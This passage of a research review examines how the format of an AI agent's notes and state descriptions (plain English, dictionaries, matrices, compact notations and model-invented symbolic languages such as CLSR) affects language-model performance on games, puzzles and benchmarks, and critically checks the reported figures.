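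The table gives some support to the rebuilding explanation. The gap falls from 80.5 points at low effort to 35.9 at max, as one would expect if a model that thinks longer can reconstruct more of what it lost. But longer thinking may also produce better notes, which would narrow the gap too.

The results with reasoning off are harder to explain. If Astra produced no hidden reasoning at that setting, the Provider Adapter had none to retain, yet the score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. Most of that gain would then have to come from compaction or some other difference between the harnesses. The whole gap can't be credited to hidden reasoning until ARC Prize explains what the preserved state contains when reasoning is off.

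Losing old messages doesn't always do so much damage. The Duck, which won the first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize using a small open model, also drops its oldest messages, but it keeps the game state in Python variables, so the facts survive (ARC Prize, 2026). Zeng and colleagues report that Sol scored 95.35% on the public games when it wrote each game's rules as a program. That figure is self-reported and includes the better of two scores for games that went badly at first. Even so, it suggests that a human-readable record can hold most of what an agent needs. Both agents could run code, though, so the same may not be true of notes that an agent can only read.

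None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the notation. OpenAI and ARC Prize each simultaneously changed how hidden reasoning and old records were handled. The Provider Adapter's compacted record may also contain shorthand that outsiders cannot see, so Astra could be using the same symbols under both harnesses. A high score with the Provider Adapter is therefore not evidence that Astra can do without them.

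Two more runs would separate the effects of the settings: one with reasoning retained and old messages truncated, and one with reasoning discarded and compaction on. Researchers would still need the plain-English experiment described earlier to isolate the effect of the notation. Maximum effort under the Standard harness would suit that experiment because its score of 62.7% leaves room to rise or fall, and it was the cheapest Standard run.

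The plain-English and shorthand notes should also be equally long, since a model that writes more may do better because it can reason for longer. A limit of, say, 100 tokens on both kinds of notes would remove that advantage, but the shorthand would fit more facts into the same space. That difference would probably explain any lower scores with the English notes.

Testing whether symbols work better than words for the same facts requires another comparison. For example, a second model could translate each shorthand note into sentences before the agent reads it back. The agent would still choose what to record, and only the form of the notes it reads would change.

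### When a short note is enough

It is much easier to say what an agent's notes must contain in Hangman, where the host chooses a secret word and the player guesses letters. A model that chooses the word in hidden reasoning and then loses that reasoning no longer has a word. In November 2025, Gemini 3 chose "GALAXY" as its secret word. On the next turn, it denied that the word contained an A because it was now reasoning from "JUNGLE".

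Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, argue that no model can play Hangman properly if it sees only the public conversation. Suppose two words fit everything said so far, and the player guesses a letter that occurs in only one of them. The model has the same probability of answering yes whichever word it chose earlier, so it cannot be right in both cases.

This argument holds only if the choice of word varies between games, because a model that always chose "planet" could play consistently with no memory. GPT-OSS 120B, one of the models in the experiment, chose "planet" far more often than any other word, which may explain some of its few successes without memory.

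The model played four turns with a scripted player, and the researchers then split the conversation into several copies. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others they asked whether each of five candidates was the word. The candidates included the revealed word, and all five fitted the game so far. The model passed if it confirmed the revealed word, rejected the other four and had not given the secret away earlier. In a second task, the model played a patient with a hidden illness and answered questions about symptoms.

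The researchers tested two sizes each of the open model families GPT-OSS and Qwen3, running 50 episodes per condition. The table gives the percentage of episodes passed, with Hangman first and the diagnosis task second. In both rows with notes, the model rewrote the whole memory at each update.

| Memory arrangement | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public conversation only | 2 / 2 | 12 / 26 | 4 / 12 | 12 / 14 |
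| Hidden reasoning retained | 94 / 66 | 82 / 54 | 94 / 16 | 98 / 82 |
| Private notes, updated every turn | 76 / 70 | 98 / 96 | 92 / 18 | 100 / 56 |
| Private notes, updated when the model chooses | 50 / 46 | 72 / 50 | 12 / 14 | 78 / 26 |

Four existing memory systems, which store and retrieve parts of the conversation, passed at most 14% of the Hangman episodes. They could find the rules and the earlier guesses, but the secret word had never appeared in the conversation.

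In Hangman, notes updated every turn did about as well as retained reasoning for three of the four models, and they were usually under 100 tokens, roughly a tenth the length of the retained reasoning. Results can evidently differ by 10 or 15 points between runs, so the table doesn't prove that notes are better for GPT-OSS 120B. When Baldelli and colleagues repeated that model's Hangman test with the split after two, four, six or eight turns, it passed 94% to 100% of episodes with retained reasoning, compared with 82% in the main experiment.

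Short notes probably work so well here because the public record is missing only one word. In ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, an agent may not know which facts will matter 50 actions later. The diagnosis results also show that memory isn't always the main obstacle. Qwen3 32B passed no more than 20% of episodes under any arrangement, and it often revealed the illness.

The notes in this experiment were also quite different from Astra's shorthand. The researchers told the model to divide its notes into goals and plans, facts and knowledge, and active notes, and explained what belonged in each section. They also asked it to be concise and warned that its reasoning would disappear after the reply. One sample lists the secret word "planet", the remaining lives, the guessed letters and the current pattern under plain English labels. The model could choose its wording, but it had little reason to invent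 symbols.

How the model updated the notes made a large difference. In one arrangement, a separate call to the model revised the notes after each reply and could see the hidden reasoning behind it. In the other, the model had to decide when to update its notes while also playing the game. The prescribed sections were the same in both, but Qwen3 32B passed 92% of Hangman episodes with the separate call and 12% without it. The Standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 is closer to the second, harder arrangement, since the agent writes its notes as it plays.

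## Experiments on how the format of the state affects performance

Researchers have already run a version of the plain-English comparison on smaller models. They kept the game and the model the same and changed only how the prompt described the state. Wong and colleagues did this most thoroughly, testing eight open models without further training. The models had between 3.8 and 70 billion parameters, the values a model learns in training. Each prompt contained a fixed manual for the game, a description of the state and a list of actions.

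The models played three kinds of game. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves three disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In Messenger, the agent collects a message on a grid and takes it to a goal while avoiding an enemy. BabyAI is a set of tasks, such as opening a door or fetching an object, in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings. In 1994, Jiajie Zhang and Donald Norman used the Tower of Hanoi for a similar purpose and found that people solved some versions of the puzzle much more easily than others, although the underlying problem was the same.

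### One position in three formats

At the start of the puzzle, all the disks are on peg A, with the largest (disk 2) at the bottom. In English, the position reads roughly like this:

> Peg A holds disks 2, 1 and 0, from bottom to top. Pegs B and C are empty.

As a dictionary, which pairs each name with a value, it is

`{"A":[2,1,0], "B":[], "C":[]}`

and as a matrix it is

`[[2,1,0], [-1,-1,-1], [-1,-1,-1]]`

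All three versions contain the same facts. In the dictionary, each peg is labeled with its name, and empty brackets mean an empty peg. In the matrix, the reader has to remember that each row is a peg, 0 is a disk, and -1 fills unused places so that all rows have the same length.

An agent's score in the Tower of Hanoi is the number of disks on the goal peg at the end of the episode, divided by three. This is a crude measure of progress. The shortest solution takes seven moves, after which the goal peg holds 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3 disks in turn. An agent that makes one correct move and then gets stuck scores 0.33, while one that gets stuck after three correct moves scores 0. An agent that scores 0.67 may be one move from the end, or it may have put the two smaller disks on the goal peg and need to take them off again.

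### English against symbols

The table gives average scores for the seven models in this comparison. In Messenger, the symbolic format is a grid of letters and dots with a legend. An asterisk marks a difference from English that is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

| Model | Hanoi: English | Hanoi: dictionary | Hanoi: matrix | Messenger: English | Messenger: symbols |
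|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Phi3-3.8B | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| LLaVA-7B | 0.12 | 0.01* | 0.00* | 0.44 | 0.29* |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.03* | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Phi4-14B | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.39* |
| Llama3.3-70B | 0.67 | 0.27* | 0.22* | 0.45 | 0.40 |

Symbols were significantly worse than English in 7 of these 21 comparisons and significantly better in none. The largest model, Llama3.3-70B, had the largest drop. It put two disks on the goal peg on average when it read English, and fewer than one when it read either symbolic format. DeepSeek-R1-14B did better with the dictionary, but over ten runs the difference could easily be due to chance. In a January 2026 preprint, Wong and colleagues had marked one gain from symbols as significant, the small improvement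 of LLaVA-Phi3-3.8B with the dictionary, but it was no longer significant after the correction in the peer-reviewed version.

These results are less favourable to symbols than those of Chain-of-Symbol, a 2024 prompting method by Hu and colleagues. Chain-of-Symbol described situations in symbols, which reduced token use and improved planning in some settings.

Transcripts show that with the matrix, some models mistook -1 for a disk they could move, and Llama3.1-8B kept trying to move a disk from the empty peg B. LLaVA-7B made the same kind of mistake with the dictionary. By contrast, in its successful games, DeepSeek-R1-14B used the empty brackets to rule out illegal moves before planning.

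In Messenger, the models confused the objects with one another. The manual uses synonyms, so an object called a "wizard" in the manual may be a "mage" in the game's own description. With the grid, a model has to match the manual's word to the word in the legend and then to a letter on the map, and one wrong match may lead it into the enemy. Scores in Messenger run from 0 for the worst reward to 1 for the best, with zero reward at 0.5, so DeepSeek-R1-14B's fall from 0.58 to 0.39 was a change from slightly positive rewards to negative ones.

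Another Messenger format added coordinates to the English text, and agents that read it often moved away from their goal. They may have misread the order of the coordinates. In the printed example, the agent is at (5,5) and an airplane two steps to its west is at (5,3), so the row comes first. A model that assumed the column came first would look for the airplane to the north or south. Astra had less opportunity to make this mistake in its ARC-AGI-3 notes, because its control map used the same coordinates it had to send when it clicked.

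Wong and colleagues suspect that training explains much of the difference between models. The developers of the Qwen2.5 models report emphasizing code and JSON, and DeepSeek-R1-14B derives from a Qwen2.5 model. Their explanation is plausible but hard to test with seven models. Qwen2.5VL-7B scored the same in all three Hanoi formats, so its training seems to have prevented losses without improving its score. Training alone also can't explain why DeepSeek-R1-14B did better with symbols in one game and worse in another.

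### Writing the state in an assigned format

The models in that experiment only read the state, whereas an agent that keeps notes also writes it. *VAGEN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to describe the current state and predict the next one on every turn from pictures of the game. Separate versions were trained to write these descriptions in English, as a dictionary, or as a small grid of symbols.

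English gave the highest success rate in both grid puzzles. In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, the rate was 0.61 with English, 0.49 with symbols and 0.28 with the dictionary. In FrozenLake, where the player walks around holes in the ice, it was 0.71 with English, 0.49 with symbols and 0.63 with the dictionary. Every version had been trained in its own format, so training alone evidently did not make the symbolic formats as good as English.

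The dictionary did slightly better than English in tasks with a robot arm, 0.94 against 0.91. The whole difference came from one of four tasks, so it is weak evidence for dictionaries. But Wang and colleagues offer a sensible explanation. They point out that the prompt in the robot tasks already listed object positions as numbers, while in the grid puzzles the model had to estimate coordinates from a picture. ARC-AGI-3 resembles the robot tasks in this respect, since its frames arrive as numbers.

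### Records the model writes and records it receives

Wong and colleagues also ran two tests comparing a record the model wrote with a perfect one produced by a program. In the first, the records were maps, and the task was to find a particular object in BabyAI and pick it up. The model drew a small map in text characters before acting, a method called Visualization-of-Thought. The prompt suggested symbols such as `A` for the agent and `#` for a wall but left the details to the model, so these maps are the closest thing in the study to a self-invented notation.

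The other test concerned summaries in the Tower of Hanoi, where the model's own short summary replaced the full history in the prompt.

| Record and model | Without it | Model's own | Perfect one supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map, Qwen2.5VL-7B | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| Map, LLaVA-7B | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Map, LLaVA-Phi3-3.8B | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Summary, DeepSeek-R1-14B | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
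| Summary, Llama3.1-8B | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Summary, LLaVA-Phi3-3.8B | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.00 |

Qwen2.5VL-7B performed much better when it drew its own map, but being given a correct map did not help. The scores correspond to 6 successes in 25 runs without a map, 17 with its own map and 4 with the perfect one. The gap between its own map and the perfect one is more than four times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between 6 and 4 successes is too small to show that the perfect map did any harm.

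This result comes from one model in one task. The other two models gained little or nothing from either kind of map. In a simpler task, which only required walking to an object, drawing a map lowered Qwen2.5VL-7B's success rate from 0.96 to 0.60. A larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B, rose from 1 success in 10 to 10 in 10 on the pick-up task when it drew its own maps, but it was not tested with perfect maps.

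The two prompts also differed in more than the map. The map prompt required a map, notes on how it had changed, a short chain of reasoning, an action with a reason and an updated summary, while the ordinary prompt required only an action and a reason. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the extra writing. A run in which the model described its surroundings in prose of the same total length would show whether the map itself mattered.

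With summaries the order was reversed, and the two better models did best when given a perfect summary. However, DeepSeek-R1-14B scored only 0.08 higher with the perfect summary than with its own, which could easily be chance with five runs per condition. The safer conclusion is that the perfect summary was at least about as good as the model's own. LLaVA-Phi3-3.8B scored zero with the perfect summary, apparently because it could not act on a bare description of the position.

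An agent solving the Tower of Hanoi has nothing to store, so this result isn't evidence that notes work as storage. The current observation shows every disk, and the best next move depends only on where the disks are now. The perfect summary gave the position and the goal, which were already elsewhere in the prompt. Its benefit must have come mainly from removing the long history, or perhaps from repeating the important facts. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) gives some support to the first explanation. In that experiment, agents choosing routes in a traffic game settled into a stable pattern more readily when they had summaries and saw less of what other players had done. The experiment used only one model and one kind of game.

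Storage matters more in BabyAI, where an object can drop out of view. Good summaries kept the location of the goal and the progress so far. Bad ones sometimes recorded that the agent had picked up an object when it had not, so the agent stopped before finishing the task. In Messenger, Llama3.1-8B wrote that it had no message yet and that a scientist, a ship and a robot were nearby. This was true but left out the distances, which the agent needed to choose a direction.

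The exact sizes of these effects are unreliable. DeepSeek-R1-14B scored 0.49 in Hanoi with its own summary in this test and 0.70 in another part of the study. Wong and colleagues also report that summaries raised the same model's Messenger score from 0.53 to 1.00, with a standard deviation of 0.17. Those last two figures cannot both be right, because 1.00 is the maximum score, so an average of 1.00 would require every run to score 1.00 and the standard deviation would be zero.

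### Reasoning, storage and familiar symbols

Writing can help an agent in at least three ways, which the two tests make easier to tell apart. One is that writing can be a way of reasoning. To draw a map, Qwen2.5VL-7B had to work out where each object was in relation to the others, and that work may have helped it more than the finished map did. A model that is given a map can skip this work.

A note can also store a fact that the agent will need after the evidence has disappeared. In that case, it should not matter who wrote the note, as long as it is correct and the agent can read it. A perfect note should be at least as good as the agent's own.

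The third possibility is that a model chooses symbols it reads well. Wong and colleagues suggest this as another reason why the perfect maps failed. A program generated those maps, so their layout and symbols may have been unfamiliar to the model, whereas a model drawing its own map can use patterns that were common in its training data.

This account fits the one correct briefing that did help a model. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* describes a difficult ARC-AGI-3 level on which an agent used up its actions on objects that did nothing. After the developer described the objects' roles and the game's mechanics, the agent finished the level in 6 actions. Unlike the perfect map, the briefing described how the game worked, which the agent had failed to discover. This was a single trial, so the number of actions means little, but it shows that a model can benefit from a record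 it did not write.

An experiment could separate the three effects by changing what happens to an agent's notes:

- **Deleting each note once the agent has acted.** If the score stays the same, the notes helped mainly as reasoning.
- **Letting another copy of the model write the notes.** The agent would receive the same kind of record without doing the work of writing it. If it plays just as well, the contents matter more than the writing.
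- **Supplying a perfect record in the agent's own symbols.** If this works where a perfect record in a programmer's symbols fails, familiarity matters.

Astra's notes probably mix stored information, such as its control map, with the results of earlier reasoning, such as its plan for the mechanisms. Deleting the plan would probably hurt Astra's performance less than deleting the control map, because Astra might be able to work out the plan again without making a move.

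### Whether format matters for stronger models

The models in Wong and colleagues' study are much weaker than Astra or Opus 5, and the best test with stronger models used a different kind of task. In *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems*, McMillan (2026) asked 11 models to write database queries from a description of the database. The description came in four formats: JSON, YAML (indented names and values), Markdown (more like ordinary documentation), and TOON (a compact notation designed to save tokens).

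Overall accuracy was 75.4% with YAML, 74.9% with Markdown and 72.3% with both JSON and TOON, a difference that was not significant. The choice of model mattered far more. The three strongest models, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 86.0%, compared with 64.6% for the open models.

For those three strongest models, the best and worst formats were 2 to 5 points apart, roughly what chance would produce if the formats were equally good. If the main experiment's 8,401 runs were split evenly, each combination of model and format would have at most 191. At 85% accuracy, the best and worst of four equally good formats would then typically be about 5 points apart. Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, had a wider gap of 12 points. Llama 4 Maverick had the widest, answering 71% of the questions correctly with Markdown and 51% with JSON. An older Llama model had also done badly with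 JSON-like text in the Tower of Hanoi, so Llama models may share this weakness.

The strongest models can therefore probably read the same facts about equally well in several common formats. This result may not apply to game notes, because McMillan's database did not change while the model was working, and none of the models had to update a record hundreds of times. If symbols help Astra copy and revise its notes accurately, this experiment could not have detected that benefit.

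The compact notation TOON made files about 25% smaller than YAML did, yet the models used 38% more tokens on average with it. They looked up facts with text searches, and because TOON's keywords were unfamiliar, some first tried patterns from better-known formats. In the worst case, Claude Haiku 4.5 needed 16 searches, compared with 3 for the same question in YAML.

Writing an unfamiliar notation is difficult too. *Are LLMs Ready for TOON?* (2026) reports that models wrote about 26% fewer tokens in TOON than in JSON, but their scores for correct structure were about 39% lower. *Notation Matters* (2026) cites a finding that the instructions needed to teach a model TOON can cancel out the token savings on short outputs. A notation that the model invents itself largely avoids these problems, since nobody has to teach it to the model and it has no official grammar to break. This advantage lasts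 only as long as the model interprets its symbols consistently.

The format in which the game is shown can still greatly affect a strong model's performance. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Gemini 3.1 Pro played the first level of an ARC-AGI-3 maze game. With the frame as raw numbers, it used 200 to 300 actions and did not finish. With a picture of the same frame, it needed 12 to 24 actions, close to the human baseline of about 10. This was again a single trial.

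*Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025), however, found that showing the older, static ARC puzzles as images lowered scores compared with text. In those puzzles the model has to produce an exact grid, so precise values matter, while in a maze it mostly has to see which places connect. For similar static puzzles, *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) compared nine text formats, including coordinate lists and symbols, and settled on comma-separated rows of numbers. It also let the models explain their reasoning in any form, because prescribed templates had given poor results.

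### Which formal language suits which model

Logic puzzles allow a stricter comparison of notations. A model translates each puzzle into a formal language, and a separate program called a solver works out the answer. In *Intermediate Languages Matter*, Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025) compared four such languages on seven models. Average accuracy ranged from 46% for Pyke, a language of if-then rules, to 65% for first-order logic, the standard notation of logic textbooks.

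Two of the four languages expressed exactly the same logic, one in textbook-style syntax and the other in the syntax of NLTK, a Python library. A converter turned the first into the second before the solver ran, so the only difference was what the model had to write. The smallest DeepSeek model scored 33% with the textbook syntax and 16% with the NLTK syntax. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, scored 77% and 84%, a difference within the margin of error. Syntax alone can evidently have a large effect on a small model's score, but the best syntax for one model may not be the best for another.

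Many of the errors were small syntax mistakes in unfamiliar languages. Models left out line breaks in Pyke. In answer set programming (ASP), they combined the signs for its two kinds of negation in one expression, which the solver rejected. Beiser and colleagues suspect that models write best in languages they saw often in training. The wording of the prompt also made a large difference. GPT-4o-mini averaged 73% with first-order logic and reached 100% with its best combination of prompt and puzzle set, so a comparison that uses only one prompt per language could easily misidentify the best language.

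Models that reason better may lose less performance when they use formal notation. *Do Large Language Models Excel in Complex Logical Reasoning with Formal Language?* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary text with Python and two languages for logical constraints on 66 sets of problems. Text was best overall for every model except QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, and the smallest models lost the most performance with formal languages. The best format also depended on the problem. GPT-4o did best with text on questions about humour and style, but with Python when tracking objects that changed places, which is much closer to what an agent does in a game.

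A language's suitability depends on how easily it can express what a problem requires, as well as on how familiar it is to the model. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) compares ASP with SMT, a language for constraints that models have probably seen more often. SMT did better on puzzles with fixed constraints. On BoardgameQA, where a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion, ASP reached 82.1% and SMT 60.1%, and the SMT programs often returned "unknown". An agent in an unfamiliar game has the same problem when a rule turns out to have an exception. If it has written `red=reset` and then crosses a red tile safely while carrying a key, it needs a way to write "unless", which English already has but the model would have to add to its shorthand.

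## Experiments in which models design their own notations

In most of the experiments on format, people chose the notation. In *When LLMs Develop Languages*, Pei, Huang and Wang (2026) instead asked language models to invent compact languages for answering questions, then kept the languages that produced correct answers in few tokens. They call this method Communicative Language Symbolism Routing (CLSR).

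### How CLSR makes a language

The researchers put a few dozen solved questions from a benchmark's training set in the prompt and tell the model to design a symbolic language "to minimize the number of tokens while maintaining the reasoning capacity". They ask for names, a syntax and rules of use, but leave the details to the model. They repeat the request with different examples and high randomness to collect about 100 languages.

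CLSR stores each language as a card, a text of 500 to 2,000 tokens. The card lists the symbols, what they mean, how to combine them and when to use them. It also records how accurate the language has been, how many tokens its answers took and where it tends to fail.

The model then uses each language to answer a new batch of training questions. CLSR selects the correct answers, giving priority to the shortest. It shows the model these answers and the languages used to write them, then prompts it for improved languages that keep what worked and drop redundant symbols. The best languages also pass unchanged into the next generation. Pei and colleagues ran their tests with the fifth generation, after a search that took several days on eight graphics cards.

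When a new question arrives, the same model acts as a router. It identifies one or two subjects, such as algebra, then reads a one-line summary of each language for those subjects. One summary begins `[ALG1] linear/eq | perf:.81/42`, which means the language suits linear equations, gave correct answers 81% of the time and typically used 42 tokens. For an easy question, the router picks one language. For harder ones, it can take a majority vote among answers in several languages, or use one language to set up a physics problem and another to solve the equations. The models invented the languages but not this selection system, whose plan format the researchers designed.

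### One question in an invented language

The router picked the following language for a question from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. These are a few of its entries:

| Meaning | Entry on the card |
|---|---|
| Mean | `Me = (1 + 2 + 3)/3` |
| Sum of squares | `Ss = x^2 + y^2` |
| Volume of a sphere | `Vs = (4/3)πr^3` |
| Area of a triangle | `At = (1/2)bh` |
| Area of a trapezoid | `At = (1/2)(a + b)h` |

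Most of this notation is ordinary mathematics with two-letter labels added, and the label `At` has two meanings. In worked solutions, `St1`, `St2` and so on number the steps, and `An` introduces the answer.

The problem is to count the ways eight people can sit around a circular table if no two of Alice, Bob and Eve sit next to each other, treating rotations as the same. The left column below shows the model's entire working, and the right column shows what each line means.

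| Line written by the model | Value |
|---|---|
| `Cs n = 8`, `Cs k = 3` | 8 people, 3 of whom must sit apart |
| `St1 total = (n - 1)!` | 5,040 |
| `St2 fix = (n - k - 1)!` | 24 |
| `St3 gap = (n - k)` | 5 |
| `Re ways = total * fix * gap` | 604,800 |
| `An "Total ways = 1440"` | 1,440 |

The answer, 1,440, is correct, but the formula above it gives 604,800, so a reader who trusted the notation would learn the wrong method. One correct method is to seat the other five people first, which can be done in 4! = 24 ways and leaves five gaps. Alice then has five gaps to choose from, Bob four and Eve three, so the total is 24 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 1,440. The model may have remembered the answer or worked it out without writing the steps.

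CLSR's selection process checks only the final answer and the length, so it can't catch this kind of mistake. Pei and colleagues warn that the traces may not faithfully explain what happens inside the model.

Another example, which asks for the mean of all three-digit palindromes, works better. The model lists the numbers, counts 90 of them and writes `d: S = sum(P); t: S = 49500; c: mean = S / n`. This gives the correct answer, 550. But the model writes only the result of adding the 90 numbers, the one laborious step, without showing the working.

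The cards also contain mistakes. The one for AIME, a harder mathematics competition, includes a sequence that starts with 20 and 21, where each later term is

t(n) = (5t(n−1) + 1) / (25t(n−2))

One card gives 21/100 as both the third and the 2020th term of a sequence. The third term is actually 53/250, and because the sequence repeats every five terms, the 2020th equals the fifth, 101/525. A science card has 2 grams of hydrogen and 32 grams of oxygen making 36 grams of water, although the ingredients weigh only 34 grams. The router chose both cards and the model still answered the example questions correctly, so a card may help more by showing a style of working than through its content.

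### The budget and the lower bound

Pei and colleagues state the goal as a constrained optimisation:

maximise P(ŷ = y) subject to E[C] ≤ B

Here ŷ is the model's answer, y is the correct one, C is the total number of tokens generated by the router and the languages, and B is the budget. The constraint applies to the average, so CLSR can use more tokens on hard questions if it uses fewer on easy ones.

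They also derive a lower bound on the expected number of tokens, which is the information needed about the answer divided by the most information one token can carry. A higher accuracy target increases the information needed, and a denser notation increases what each token can carry.

A multiple-choice question with four equally likely options shows how weak this bound is. Someone who hasn't worked out the answer has 2 bits of uncertainty. Answering with 90% accuracy requires only about 1.37 bits, because the formula allows for some errors. A single token naming the right option can carry 2 bits, so the bound is less than one token. It limits how briefly a model can state an answer, but does not show how much the model must write to find it. Pei and colleagues find their results consistent with denser tokens, but they do not measure the information per token.

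### Accuracy and tokens on seven benchmarks

The table compares CLSR with chain of thought, which is ordinary step-by-step reasoning in English. Each cell gives the change in accuracy (in percent) and then the change in average generated tokens.

| Benchmark | LLaMA3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (professional knowledge) | 38.6 → 38.9; 960 → 320 | 71.1 → 70.3; 1,789 → 356 | 60.2 → 60.4; 276 → 96 | 67.5 → 68.1; 405 → 118 |
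| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 30.4 → 30.8; 1,209 → 362 | 73.2 → 73.1; 5,380 → 1,326 | 49.1 → 47.7; 1,085 → 228 | 54.2 → 54.0; 983 → 209 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 84.9 → 84.3; 124 → 52 | 92.2 → 92.4; 433 → 198 | 90.9 → 91.2; 243 → 89 | 91.3 → 91.6; 216 → 91 |
| MATH-500 | 51.6 → 48.2; 704 → 257 | 91.2 → 88.1; 3,544 → 1,753 | 87.2 → 86.8; 878 → 257 | 89.3 → 89.4; 845 → 206 |
| AIME 2021–24 | 6.1 → 6.2; 1,705 → 1,035 | 86.2 → 82.5; 8,190 → 2,979 | 46.1 → 43.7; 4,234 → 2,361 | 46.8 → 45.2; 4,572 → 2,038 |
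| ScienceQA (school science) | 61.3 → 61.4; 51 → 18 | 71.3 → 71.5; 125 → 30 | 77.8 → 77.8; 75 → 35 | 79.2 → 80.2; 81 → 39 |
| HotpotQA (combining several facts) | 45.1 → 45.5; 32 → 14 | 55.8 → 54.5; 213 → 43 | 66.4 → 66.4; 134 → 48 | 68.4 → 68.8; 165 → 55 |

Pei and colleagues claim a 3- to 6-fold reduction in tokens, but only 12 of the 28 comparisons reach threefold. The median reduction is about 2.8-fold and the largest is 5-fold. Accuracy falls by more than 1.5 points only on the competition mathematics benchmarks, MATH-500 and AIME. AIME also has some of the smallest token reductions, between 1.6- and 2.7-fold, perhaps because its problems need many intermediate results that no notation can leave out.

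Accuracy also depends on the number of rounds. On AIME, Qwen3-8B scored 38.4% with one round, using 1,047 tokens, and 46.8% with three rounds, using 3,314 tokens. The three-round setting was about as accurate as chain of thought and used a quarter fewer tokens. The researchers describe it as a small majority-vote ensemble, so some of the accuracy comes from voting rather than from the languages.

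### What the search adds

Later generations of languages were more accurate and used fewer tokens, but the gains levelled off after a few rounds. Using more "agents" to invent languages also generally improved accuracy. In this paper, an agent is a separate model call with its own examples and random seed, and it does not act in an environment.

Starting the search with more languages helped slightly. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B scored 85.4% with 275 tokens when the search began with 10 languages, and 86.6% with 248 tokens when it began with 200. Chain of thought used 878 tokens, so starting with only 10 languages still achieved most of the reduction in tokens.

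Different runs produced different languages but nearly the same results. Over five runs, Qwen3-8B averaged 86.8% on MATH-500, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. So the exact choice of symbols probably matters little.

Brevity alone doesn't explain the results either. Chain-of-Draft, a method that limits each reasoning step to about five words, scored only 74.5% on the same benchmark with the same model and used 389 tokens. The invented languages may have scored higher because they specify what to keep, such as named variables and intermediate values, which a word limit doesn't do.

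### Languages shared between subjects and models

To test transfer between subjects, Pei and colleagues removed the languages developed for the subject being tested. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by at most 0.7 points on the three benchmarks they tried, and its token use rose by between 4% and 14%. This result is not very surprising, because habits such as naming variables and labelling steps are useful in many subjects.

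The languages transferred less evenly between models. Qwen3-8B scored 86.8% on MATH-500 with its own languages and 81.8% with those of the smaller Qwen3-4B. On GPQA, the same switch lowered its score from 47.7% to 42.1%. Qwen3-4B lost at most 1.6 points with the larger model's languages.

In a separate test, much larger models used languages that Qwen3-8B had invented. Llama 3.1-70B scored 63.4% on MATH-500 with 242 tokens, compared with 64.3% and 725 tokens for chain of thought. On GPQA it scored slightly higher than with chain of thought. This is the best evidence that a model from another family can use an invented notation, but the test didn't compare these languages with any that Llama had invented for itself. Qwen3-32B's accuracies in this test are identical to those in the main results, so they don't provide that comparison either.

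Researchers have long studied how codes emerge when artificial systems have to communicate. Pei and colleagues connect CLSR to two ideas from the study of language, the principle of least effort and iterated learning. According to the principle of least effort, people give short forms to things they mention often. In iterated learning, each generation learns from a limited sample of what the previous one produced. Patterns that are easy to reconstruct from a small sample survive, so the language tends to become more regular.

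CLSR resembles iterated learning because the model rebuilds each generation of languages from a selection of short, correct answers. But in the main experiments the same model writes and reads the symbols, so two speakers never have to work out a shared meaning. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that the languages are not independent of human language, since the models learned from human text and the prompt sets the goal. This helps explain why people can still read much of the notation.

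### The cost of reading the card

CLSR's main figures include only generated tokens. The model also reads the card and the router's summaries, which bring the input for each question to roughly 500 to 2,000 tokens. Pei and colleagues therefore report a second measure for Qwen3-8B that also includes input tokens, at a reduced weight because they assume the server can reuse cards it has already processed.

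| Benchmark and method | Accuracy | Generated tokens | Including reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, chain of thought | 60.5% | 312 | 331 |
| MMLU-Pro, CLSR | 60.3% | 93 | 121 |
| MATH-500, chain of thought | 86.8% | 872 | 890 |
| MATH-500, CLSR | 86.6% | 245 | 283 |

By this measure, the saving falls from 3.4-fold to 2.7-fold on MMLU-Pro and from 3.6-fold to 3.1-fold on MATH-500. But the paper doesn't give the rates it used to convert reading into writing, and the result depends heavily on them.

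In the main results, Qwen3-8B generates 621 fewer tokens with CLSR on MATH-500. If the card adds 1,000 tokens of input, CLSR is cheaper there as long as an input token costs less than 62% as much as an output token. On ScienceQA, the model generates only 40 fewer tokens, so an input token would have to cost less than 4% as much. An invented language therefore makes most sense for problems that need long answers.

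The longer prompt adds little delay. On the researchers' hardware, a prompt of 2,048 tokens took about 0.2 seconds longer to process than one of 512, roughly the time needed to generate 17 tokens.

The lowest counts are harder to explain. LLaMA3-8B averaged 14 generated tokens on HotpotQA, and Pei and colleagues say such totals include the router's output. But they also say a routing plan takes "a few tens" of tokens, which would leave no room for an answer.

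### Shorthand styles that people supply

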